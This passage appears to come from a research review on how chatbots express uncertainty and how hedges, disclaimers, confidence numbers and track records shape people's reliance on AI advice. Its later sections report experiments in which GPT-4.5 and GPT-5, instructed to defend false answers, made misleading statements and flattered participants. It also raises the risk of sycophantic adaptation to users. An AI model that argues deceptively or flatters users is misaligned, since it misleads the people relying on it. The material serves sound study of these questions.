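| Version | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 85.5 | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Description of the chosen piece added | 85.7 | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Description, and hedges on wrong moves | 58.5 | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Description, and hedges when the model was unsure | 56.6 | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
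| Original message, with the board visible | 83.3 | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

With the original messages, which often just repeated the person's own vague words, participants couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description of the chosen piece helped considerably, although the AI sounded just as confident. The researchers then used the answer key to add hedges to about half of the wrong moves. This helped further, and participants judged the moves about as well as people who could see the board.

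A real product has no answer key, so in the fourth version the researchers used the model's estimate of how likely each piece was to be the right one, and added a hedge when the probability was spread over many pieces. The AI sounded about as unsure as in the third version, but participants chose no better than they had with the description alone. The gap was smaller, at 10.0 points against 21.5, though this difference was not statistically significant. Participants accepted 49% of right moves that carried one of these hedges, compared with 87% of the same moves without it.

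The problem was that the model's measure of uncertainty barely separated wrong moves from right ones. Of the 42 moves that got a hedge, 29 (69%) were wrong, but about 64% of all the moves were wrong, so placing the hedges at random would have done nearly as well. A better measure could produce better results. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' confidence did separate right answers from wrong ones, and wording that matched it helped readers do the same. The participants in Poelitz and colleagues' study may also have had less reason to be careful, because they judged recordings and didn't face the consequences of their choices.

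Other interventions have mostly lowered people's trust in general. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated numbers from pictures. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each one reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but people generally got no better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. In some conditions, they became more confident after accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice.

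### When the adviser is a person

In 2018, the psychologists Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons reported 11 studies in which people forecast an uncertain event after receiving advice from another person. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure" than of confident ones. But they did not think less of advisers who expressed uncertainty about the event itself, by giving a probability or a range or by calling one outcome "more likely" than another.

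Kim and colleagues found something similar for a search engine. "I'm not sure" made people less willing to use it, but "It's not clear" did not. The comparison is loose because the other studies concerned forecasts, while this one concerned medical facts that were already known.

Between people, personal wording can also make a hedge more persuasive. Kim and colleagues cite marketing research by Oba and Berger in which "I feel like" persuaded people more than "It feels like". With the search engine, however, first-person hedges made people agree less. Kim and colleagues attribute both effects to people paying more attention to first-person messages, which strengthens the recommendation in the marketing research and the warning from the search engine. By the same reasoning, "I am sure" could make a wrong answer from a chatbot more harmful.

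None of this shows whether people react differently to the same hedge when it comes from a machine, and an experiment that tests this directly is hard to find. Such an experiment would attribute identical hedged advice to a person and to an AI, and compare how often people accept it when it is right and when it is wrong. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), participants saw identical advice next to a small icon of either a person or a computer. The same design would work if "I'm not sure, but" were added to half of the advice.

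People expect machines to be confident, so a machine's hedge could alarm them more than a colleague's. Or they might dismiss it as standard wording that the company adds to everything. The nearest evidence concerns delays, which can also signal doubt. In the study by Efendić and colleagues, the same pause made a colleague's sales forecast seem more accurate and an algorithm's seem slightly less accurate, so it would be risky to assume that hedges work the same way for people and machines.

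### A warning about the whole system

Many products carry a general warning, such as the note under ChatGPT's text box that it can make mistakes. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested such a warning in Germany in October 2023, in *AI talking science*. Their 508 participants imagined that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen with nanoparticles, and read a conversation between a user and a chatbot called ChatAI. Half of them first read a disclaimer that the sources of the chatbot's data were unknown and might be of poor quality.

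The researchers decided in advance that the smallest effect that would matter was a Cohen's *f* of 0.15. For two equal groups, Cohen's *f* is half the difference between the averages, measured in standard deviations, so this minimum is a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations.

| Rating of the chatbot | Effect of the disclaimer (*f*) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 0.07 | No |
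| Credibility of its information | 0.06 | No |
| Objectivity | 0.10 | Yes, but below the minimum |

Participants' general attitude to chatbots mattered far more, with an effect of 0.55 on trustworthiness. Many participants seem to have missed or forgotten the disclaimer, since 55% failed a question about whether they had received information on the chatbot's data. But the results were much the same when the researchers excluded them.

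ChatAI's information about sunscreen was correct, so ignoring the disclaimer harmed nobody. The ChatAI experiment measured people's opinions of the chatbot, not whether they acted on its advice. This may be why the permanent disclaimer in the 400-person experiment seemed to have a larger effect. Greussing and colleagues suggest that their disclaimer was too general and that warnings about specific claims might work better.

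Even when people notice a disclaimer, if it applies equally to every answer, it can lower their trust but can't show them which answers to check. Similarly, if a colleague ends every email with "but I'm not a lawyer," the reader learns nothing new from the phrase after the first email.

### When the machine states no doubt

Many AI answers come with no hedge. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how such answers affect people's readiness to admit that they don't know. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. They chose questions that the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

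In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the AI declined 6%. The live AI system failed to respond to about one request in ten, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. This time the rate fell from 44% without AI to 3% with it. The researchers did not preregister this replication, but three later preregistered experiments also found large drops.

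One of those experiments also measured confidence. Without AI, participants' average confidence (29.6 out of 100) roughly matched their accuracy (28% of answers right). Using AI made them badly overconfident, with average confidence rising to 75.9 while accuracy fell to 10%.

#### What money changed

In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. This is the same rule as a one-point penalty in the tests that Kalai and colleagues discuss, and it makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%. In the experiment with 843 people, a reminder of the rule appeared with every question:

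| | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI available | Right, no AI | Right, AI available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |

The money made people decline somewhat more often and consult the AI less, 4.53 times out of six instead of 5.27. People with access to the AI also gave more right answers. But they still declined far less often than people without AI, and lost more money as a result. With money at stake, 76% of their answers were wrong, so they lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with about half a cent for people without AI.

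The other two experiments gave similar results. When participants read about the money only once, at the start, the incentive did not significantly change how often they declined. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, participants declined 1% of questions without money at stake and 7% with it, compared with 35% and 39% among people without AI. Ten cents is a small incentive, and a larger one might have more effect. Ulmer and colleagues cite research suggesting that people know chatbots make things up but examine answers closely only when mistakes would have serious consequences.

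#### Was it unreasonable to rely on the AI?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But participants presumably didn't know that. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered all but one of the questions correctly when the researchers tested them, so someone used to such models had some reason to expect a right answer. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether people would decline to answer as rarely if the AI were usually right. If it were, fewer people saying "I don't know" would often be an improvement.

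When no money was at stake, participants got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. The AI must therefore have replaced some answers that they would have got right by themselves, rather than only filling gaps in what they knew.

The experiments compared AI advice with no advice and had no human adviser. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that people usually give too little weight to advice, moving only about a third of the way from their own opinion towards the adviser's. That finding comes from studies of people who already had an opinion, whereas many of these participants may have had no idea what colour the uniform was. A friend who confidently said "blue" might also have stopped them from writing "I don't know".

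The experiments also didn't vary how sure the AI's answers sounded. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that hedges would have made some participants more careful, but the medical questions in that study required a yes or no, so nobody could decline to answer. It's still unclear whether an answer like "I'm not sure, but it's blue" would lead people to admit that they don't know.

### Should a machine's doubt sound human?

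Designers who want users to notice doubtful answers can make a model hedge as people do, or they can use signals that no person would produce in conversation. Ulmer and colleagues favour the first approach, which they call anthropomimetic (human-imitating) uncertainty. They don't want models to seem more human, but they argue that people will treat a conversational program somewhat like a person whatever its designers do, so its hedges should mean what people expect.

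Ulmer and colleagues want models to use similar expressions for similarly likely claims, as individual people tend to do. They cite research showing that current models don't do this. They also want models to explain why they are unsure and to adapt to the user. People differ in knowledge and risk tolerance, so two people may act differently on the same hedge.

Adapting uncertainty words to each user could make their meaning inconsistent. If a chatbot writes "probably" to a cautious user when it is 70% confident and to a bold user when it is 90% confident, two colleagues who compare its answers about a lease will misunderstand each other. It would be safer to keep the meaning of each word fixed and adapt other things, such as how much the chatbot explains or how readily it suggests checking. A model that adapts to a user's feelings about uncertainty could also become sycophantic and give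 firm answers to people who like them.

Models should also be selective in imitating how people express doubt. If a model copied people's habit of hedging out of politeness, readers would find it harder to tell when it was unsure. It should instead copy the way a single careful speaker uses the same words for the same degree of doubt.

That vocabulary is useful only if people learn it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) notes that most experiments on AI advice use fixed formats, such as a simple cue or a static explanation. Researchers do not know how people adjust their trust over repeated natural conversations, so the benefit of a consistent vocabulary is still a prediction.

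#### Numbers

A number is less vague than "probably", but people's reactions still depend on the wording around it. Ulmer and colleagues describe a 2016 paper by Løhre and Teigen that compared statements about the speaker, such as "I am 60% certain", with statements about the world, such as "It is 60% certain". People found the statements about the world more trustworthy and the statements about the speaker more agreeable and engaging.

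When a language model expresses doubt, the wording that sounds more trustworthy is often less accurate. If a lease plainly gives an end date but the model hasn't seen it, the model is uncertain even though the lease is clear. "It is 60% certain that the lease ends in June" suggests that somebody has assessed the evidence. "I am 60% certain" correctly attributes the doubt to the model, but many people will hear it as a person's considered judgment. "It's not clear" misplaces the doubt, as the impersonal number does, and may send an employee looking for an ambiguity in a clear document.

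A more literal alternative is to state what the software measured, for example "This answer came up in 6 of 10 attempts". That sounds less like a person and doesn't imply a 60% chance of being right. But a reader could easily infer that chance, and would be wrong whenever the model repeats the same mistake.

Showing people an AI's confidence as a number doesn't always improve their decisions. Poelitz and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Zhang and co-authors in which people sensibly accepted more of an AI's high-confidence recommendations than its low-confidence ones. Their decisions didn't improve, because they also struggled with the cases that were hard for the AI. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and co-authors in which displaying numerical confidence did improve performance. People can use the number to judge when not to rely on the AI, but this helps only if they know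 something the AI doesn't or can find it out.

#### Marked passages

Long answers often mix sound claims with doubtful ones, and one hedge at the top doesn't show which are which. Software can mark the doubtful parts instead. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment that compared marks on individual tokens, signals about relations within the answer, and a single signal for the whole answer. Marks on tokens made people agree with the AI more but didn't make them better at detecting errors. One possible reason is that marking a few words makes the rest of the text look verified.

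Uncertainty signals about relations didn't increase agreement, and they made people less confident in their own final answers. They also led people to follow fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because people relied on the AI's account of its uncertainty instead of checking for themselves. A detailed display of uncertainty can make an answer look as if someone has checked it, even when no one has. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, first-person hedges seemed to encourage people to search.

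In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that people need help both noticing doubtful passages and deciding what to do about them. They first watched 12 people read long AI-written texts and highlight whatever seemed uncertain. Some highlighted a single date, and others a whole paragraph or the link between two sentences. Both very specific and vague details made readers suspicious. Some readers couldn't tell whether they were uncertain about what they had read.

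The researchers then built an interface that picks out passages to check, ranks them by importance, and explains why each may be wrong and what the reader could do about it. In a test with 18 people who could check only a limited amount, participants checked more efficiently and found the work less demanding than with simple confidence cues. The sample was small, and because the interface offered several kinds of help at once, it is hard to tell which of them made the difference.

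#### Alternative answers and questions

Software can also show the other answers a model might have given. Mei and colleagues describe a system called RELIC, which uses agreement between several responses to help people assess individual claims. If some responses give June and others give July, the employee can see the conflict and knows what to look up. Marcoccia and colleagues note that a search engine may turn up sources that disagree, which gives people a reason to pause, whereas a chatbot usually gives one decisive answer.

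Showing alternatives can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. Poelitz and colleagues found a version of this problem when they added similar-looking pieces to the puzzle. The models made many more errors, but their reported uncertainty hardly rose. They often became confident in the wrong piece instead of dividing their confidence among the similar pieces.

When doubt comes from an unclear request, asking a question can be more useful than hedging. If two pieces match "the pink piece", the person giving the instruction can say which one they meant, and a human partner would probably ask. The models seldom asked when Poelitz and colleagues replayed the instructions. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification 3.5% of the time, GPT-5.5 6.2% and GPT-5 16.7%. GPT-5 did tend to ask when a question was needed. It asked on 22.3% of turns where the AI in the original game had chosen the wrong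 piece, and on 11.1% of turns where it had chosen the right one.

A chatbot could combine these approaches by writing, "I'm not sure. Six of ten attempts gave June and four gave July, and the end date should be on the first page of the lease." The opening is a hedge a person might use, the count is something only a machine could easily provide, and the last part tells the employee where to look. To find out which parts help, researchers could remove them one at a time and record how often people accept the answer when it is right and when it is wrong.

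## Accountability and feedback for a confident speaker

If the employee's colleague says "I'm sure the lease ends in June" and it ends in May, she will probably double-check his next confident answer. She may also tell the director whose mistake it was. If he had said "I think it ends in June", he would have been less accountable for the mistake. Psychologists and philosophers describe an expression of confidence as a commitment because a speaker who sounds sure invites others to rely on the claim and risks his reputation if it is false.

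That risk makes the words informative. Suppose the colleague gains 1 point of standing when she accepts a confident answer, and loses 4 points if she later discovers that it was wrong. If *p* is his chance of being right and *d* is the chance that she would discover a mistake, sounding sure pays when

1 − 4d(1 − p) > 0

If she discovers every mistake, he gains by sounding sure only when *p* is above 75%, so she can infer that he probably has good grounds when he says "I'm sure". If she discovers half of his mistakes, the threshold drops to 50%. If she discovers a quarter or fewer, he gains by sounding sure whatever *p* is. The penalty therefore deters him from sounding sure without good grounds only if she gets enough feedback.

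### What a confident mistake costs a person

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) tested whether listeners impose this penalty, using college students as judges of witnesses. In one of its two experiments, as summarized by the British Psychological Society, a confident witness and an unconfident one gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. Participants at first found the confident witness more credible, but after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible.

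The mistake had nothing to do with the accident, so participants apparently used it to judge the witness's calibration, meaning how far to trust the witness's confidence in general. This skill seems to develop with age. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports four experiments in which adults and children aged 5 and 6 all considered an informant's confidence and accuracy, but only adults considered whether the two matched.

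In 2008, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney reported two more experiments in which participants chose between opposing witnesses. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained the choices. A confident witness who made a mistake lost credibility, but regained it when the mistake turned out to be justified.

Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, illustrate a justified mistake with a witness who confidently identifies a car's passenger, unaware that the passenger has an identical twin. They contrast him with a witness who names the right passenger, but camera footage shows he never saw the passenger's face. In their two experiments, strong evidence restored trust in a confident speaker who was wrong, and weak evidence damaged trust in one who was right. Listeners have a practical reason to judge speakers by their evidence, because a lucky guesser will probably be wrong next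 time, while a witness misled by an identical twin is unlikely to make the same mistake again.

In *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017) tested the idea of commitment more directly in four experiments. In three of them, participants received the same advice from two people, one confident and one not, and were more likely to follow the confident one. When the advice turned out to be misguided, they trusted the unconfident adviser more.

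In two of the experiments, participants chose between advisers who differed in confidence or in competence. They followed the confident adviser and the competent one, then learned that both had given bad advice. Their trust in the confident adviser fell further than their trust in the competent one. Vullioud and colleagues predicted this because only the confident adviser had persuaded them by committing to the advice. Another, simpler explanation is that one bad answer is weak evidence against someone known to be competent, but may be almost all that participants know about a stranger who merely sounded sure.

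### How confident people escape the penalty

Some people make confident mistakes for years and remain influential. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) describes research by Kennedy and co-authors in which overconfident people had high status in their groups. Even after seeing objective evidence of how these people had performed, others gave them no less status than people who had judged themselves accurately.

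Tenney and Meikle's team suspected that the difference came from how people expressed their confidence. In five experiments, participants compared an overconfident person with a cautious one, then learned how well each had performed. Confidence helped at first, whether people put it into words or showed it through their manner. Once participants knew the results, they preferred the cautious person to one who had put their overconfidence into words. But they still preferred the overconfident person to the cautious one if the overconfidence had shown only in behaviour such as tone of voice or posture.

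The proposed explanation for this advantage is plausible deniability. A person who said "I'm certain" can't deny it later, but nobody can say whether a loud voice meant 60% or 95% confidence. When participants could clearly tie a person's manner to a claim that proved false, the advantage disappeared.

Listeners also correct too little when they do notice overconfidence. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants discounted the confidence of advisers who were generally too sure, but by much less than they should have.

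Many chatbot answers sound sure because they are fluent and detailed, even without a phrase like "I'm certain". An explicit claim of certainty should be easy to prove, because a chatbot communicates only in text, which stays on the screen. But if readers treat fluency and detail as they treat a firm tone of voice, a chatbot could gain trust by sounding sure and lose little of it when it is wrong. This is an extrapolation from studies of people.

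### What carries over to a model

A colleague who is confidently wrong loses reputation, and this makes him more careful because he suffers from the loss, remembers it and is the same person the next day. A language model suffers no comparable loss. Some training methods do penalize confident mistakes more than hesitant ones, which resembles a loss of reputation, but the developer applies that penalty before a user receives the product. The user's bad experience doesn't change the model unless the developer collects it and uses it in later training.

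The mistake and her complaint stay in the text the model processes for the rest of the conversation, but a new conversation usually won't include them unless the product stores them. Even with that record, a model may not learn from it. In Cash and colleagues' sketching task, the chatbots raised their estimates of their own scores after doing worse than they had predicted.

A person's habits change gradually, whereas an update can replace a model overnight. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Cameron Jones and colleagues had this happen in the middle of their research. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an adviser in three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth, because OpenAI had deprecated the older model. Both models had to argue for an answer that the researchers assigned, whether or not it was true. The comparison below covers the same questions:

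| | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a false answer it had to defend | 4.6% | 0% |
| Flattered the participant | 40% | 8% |
| Made misleading statements when defending a false answer | 66% | 84% |

The participants also changed, from students to paid volunteers, so the difference may not be entirely due to the models. Still, a user who had learned to press GPT-4.5 until it backed down would have found that this no longer worked, because her experience was with a different system.

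In one respect, a model is easier to hold to account than a colleague, because many more people can pool their experience of it. Suppose a chatbot labels answers "99% sure" but only 90% of them are right. An employee who gets ten such answers has a 35% chance of seeing no mistakes (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so she may never suspect a problem. But if 1,000 people each get ten such answers and pool their results, they will find about 1,000 mistakes, when an accurate label would mean about 100. This method has limits, because the same model can behave differently under different companies' instructions and somebody has to check the answers.

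#### Who pays for the mistake

When a colleague is wrong, the person who made the claim also takes the blame. With a chatbot, these roles are separate. The model produces the claim, the company decides how to train and present the model, and the user may pass the claim on. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) gives the example of *Mata v. Avianca*, an American case in which lawyers submitted court decisions that an AI system had invented. The court sanctioned the lawyers.

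Companies can lose customers or face legal claims when their products are wrong, but these losses depend on the product as a whole and only loosely on whether one answer sounded too confident. The risk of losing customers can even discourage useful hedging, since Kim and colleagues' participants were least willing to reuse the search engine whose hedges helped them most. A general notice that the chatbot can make mistakes also makes it easier for a company to deny having claimed that an answer was certain, much as a person can when only their tone of voice conveyed certainty.

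### Whether a model can give an assurance

Some philosophers think that responsibility does more than encourage speakers to be careful. Richard Moran argued in 2005 that telling somebody something is a little like making a promise. A photograph of the lease is evidence of the end date whatever anyone intended by taking it. When the colleague tells the employee the date, he gives her his word, and on this view his word is itself a reason to believe him. Philosophers call this the assurance view of testimony. Applied to language models, the argument runs as follows:

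1. When a person tells a listener something, the listener gets a reason to believe it that differs in kind from evidence such as a photograph.
2. That reason exists because the speaker freely takes responsibility for the truth of the claim.
3. Only someone who can take on this responsibility, and answer for it if the claim is false, can give such a reason.
4. A language model cannot do this.
5. A model's "I'm sure" therefore gives no assurance, and is at most evidence.

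Evidence can be very good even when its source takes no responsibility for it. Most people would believe a thermometer over a friend's guess at the temperature. But if a model's "I'm sure" is only evidence, its weight should depend on how often answers containing those words have been right. For current models, that record is uneven and can change from one kind of question to another.

#### Could a model make assertions?

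Someone could reject the premise that models can't take responsibility by arguing that asserting something just means following certain public rules. In Kneer's experiments on these rules, which Pozzi and Mazzarella describe, people thought it acceptable to assert a false claim if the speaker believed it and had good evidence, but unacceptable to assert a true one on poor evidence. A system that made claims only when it had good evidence, and withdrew them when the evidence turned out to contradict them, would meet much of this standard.

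Models do sometimes withdraw claims. In the four experiments by Jones and colleagues, they abandoned their position in 8.0% of the conversations where they had to defend a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 where the answer was true. Kneer's rule also requires belief, however, and philosophers disagree about whether models have beliefs. Even if a model followed the rule perfectly, it would still be unclear who is responsible when its assurances turn out to be wrong. A chatbot faces no further consequences after it apologizes, whereas a colleague who admits his mistake still has to face the people he misled.

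#### Could the company vouch for it?

An AI company might take responsibility for what its chatbot says, even though the chatbot can't. A railway company can likewise take responsibility for its timetable, and a passenger who misses a train because of a misprint knows whom to blame.

Somebody at the railway approved each departure time, but nobody at the AI company has seen the answer about the lease, which weakens the comparison. The company could more plausibly guarantee an accuracy rate, such as 95% for answers marked "sure", and compensate customers if an independent test found a lower one. "I'm sure" would then be a real assurance about those answers as a group, but the employee would still not have anyone's word that her lease ends in June.

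#### Is reliability enough?

The most damaging objection is that a speaker's responsibility for a claim may give listeners no further reason to believe it. Suppose an intern overhears the colleague tell the employee that the lease ends in June. The colleague gave the intern no assurance, but the intern seems to have as good a reason as the employee to believe it. Both reasons depend on how often the colleague is right about such things, and a model can be right just as often.

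A defender of the assurance view can reply that the employee, unlike the intern, is entitled to complain if the date is wrong. That seems correct, but a right to complain doesn't make June any more likely, so the case for reliability is stronger on the question of what to believe. Responsibility matters for what happens after a mistake, and it also affects reliability indirectly, because people who expect to answer for their claims have a reason to check them. A model's reliability has to come from its training instead, and users have to judge that reliability from tests or experience.

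### Learning from an adviser's record

Jones and colleagues studied how well people learn from experience. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. They then spent up to five minutes discussing each of five questions with an adviser, and answered again.

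On the first four questions, some advisers argued for the right answer every time, some half the time and some never. In some conditions, participants learned the right answer after each discussion. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. The researchers measured how often participants switched to the adviser's answer and whether this depended on its record.

| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Confidence beforehand | Good record | Mixed record | Bad record |
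|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | GPT-4.5 | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Another participant | Yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | – |

The last three columns show the percentage of participants who switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question. With feedback, people followed GPT-4.5 much more often when it had a good record than when it had a bad one. Without feedback, its record made no detectable difference. The gap between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that people preferred the adviser that had always been wrong.

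The third experiment was the most demanding test because its fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and GPT-4.5 always argued for the wrong answer to it. Feedback protected people from an adviser that had been wrong all along, but not from one that had been right four times before, which talked 67% of them out of a correct answer. A user faces the same danger when an update makes a familiar chatbot worse at something it used to do well.

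Participants without feedback noticed some of the mistakes. During the first four discussions of the third experiment, GPT-4.5 persuaded 81% of the participants who disagreed with it when it argued for a true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one. But people who resisted its false answers did not become harder to persuade on the fifth question. In the second experiment, participants rated the adviser with the bad record as wrong more often than the one with the good record, but followed both about equally.

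Knowing the subject gave people some protection. Across all four experiments, people who were 50% confident in their own answer were about as easy to move towards a false answer as towards a true one. Among people who were 90% confident, true answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. People usually consult a chatbot about things they don't know, so many will lack this protection.

Even participants who had learned that the adviser was always wrong couldn't tell why. In the first experiment, they rated honest error (5.7 out of 7) about as likely as the true explanation, which was that somebody had instructed the adviser to mislead them (5.9). The distinction matters for accountability because an honest error calls for a better model, whereas deliberate deception is the fault of whoever gave the instructions.

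Ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to defend false answers, and their users can look things up, which these participants had agreed not to do. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots mislead people. The contrast between learning with and without feedback is more dependable, because it appeared both between the first two experiments and within the third, where the researchers assigned feedback at random.

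### More trust or better arguments

In the fourth experiment, participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 on 83% of questions and with human advisers on 65%. Participants may have trusted GPT-5 more, or its arguments may have been better.

Participants were already more likely to follow GPT-5 than a human on the first question, before they had seen the adviser's track record. When the adviser disagreed with them, 83% switched to GPT-5's answer, compared with 50% for a human's. The instructions called both "an advisor", so the label can't explain the difference. But 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 later identified it as an AI, and they may have suspected it from the start.

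The conversations with human advisers offer a better test, because 53% of the participants wrongly concluded that their adviser was an AI. If people simply trusted machines more, those participants should have yielded to their adviser more often. They yielded 51% of the time, compared with 47% for participants who correctly identified their adviser as a person, and the difference was not significant.

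The quality of the arguments is a more likely explanation. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers'. GPT-5 used mathematics in 59% of conversations, while the human advisers used it in 13%. The advisers were ordinary participants who often had to defend an answer they didn't believe, and some gave up or barely tried. Even when their assigned answer was true, the advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, for example that helium makes a balloon defy gravity.

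The third experiment also suggests that the label "AI" has limited influence without an argument. Some participants saw only a line in which "The LLM Assistant" named an answer, and 17% of them switched to that answer on the last question. When GPT-4.5 could argue for its answer in conversation, 42% switched.

Greater trust in GPT-5 better explains one result. A good record made GPT-5 far more persuasive than a mixed one did, but made almost no difference for human advisers. People may expect a machine to be consistent, and so treat its past answers as a better guide to its next one. But Jones and colleagues point out that the human advisers often explained right answers badly, which may have kept them from getting credit for being right. The overall gap between 83% and 65% therefore seems to come mostly from better arguing, while the benefit of a good record could come from either better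 arguing or greater trust. Beliefs about machines may matter more when there is no argument to judge. Colombatto and Fleming's participants, for example, saw only the adviser's choices, and switched more readily to an algorithm's than to a person's.

### When users question an answer

Outside experiments, users aren't told the right answer after each conversation, so they have to decide for themselves when to question a chatbot. Biswas and Lin studied 368,644 cases in which a chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied to it. The cases came from two collections of real conversations with ChatGPT and other chatbots, one of chats that people had shared publicly and one of chats that users had agreed to have recorded. A language model classified each reply as accepting the answer, checking it ("What is your source?") or challenging it ("The notice says Monday").

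Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers. Hedging was only weakly associated with either response. The ratio of checked to accepted answers was 1.10 times as high when the answer contained a hedge or a similar expression of uncertainty, and the ratio of challenged to accepted answers was 1.04 times as high. Partial refusals had a much stronger association, with ratios 1.83 times as high for checking and 2.09 times as high for challenging.

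These figures can't show that hedges caused people to check, because chatbots may hedge on answers that users would have checked anyway. The effect of a hedge may also depend on the task. When people asked for technical help, they were slightly more likely to check a hedged answer than an unhedged one, but less likely to challenge it. In that setting, a hedge may prompt users to ask a further question while giving them less to dispute.

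Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than when they wanted help with writing (5.2%). This may be partly because people who run a chatbot's code get immediate feedback when it produces an error message.

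After users had questioned one answer, they were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next. Most of this association disappeared when Biswas and Lin compared replies within the same conversation, where their estimates ranged from a decrease of 2.9 points to an increase of 7.6. Some conversations involve more questioning throughout, so the 25.5-point difference does not show that users became warier after finding a problem.

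Users also had little to check the answers against. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. A small audit suggested that about a third of those appeals were wrongly detected, which still leaves roughly 16 answers that appealed to authority for every one with a web address. Some links may have been lost when the conversations were saved. People can ask a colleague who says "it's in the contract" to point to the clause, but a chatbot that says "according to official guidance" may give them no source to open.

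Chat records miss any checking done outside the chat. "Are you sure?" counts as a check, although it only asks the system that made the claim. An employee who opens the lease, finds that the system gave the wrong end date and closes the chat isn't recorded as having checked. She knows the answer was wrong, but neither the company nor the next user finds out.
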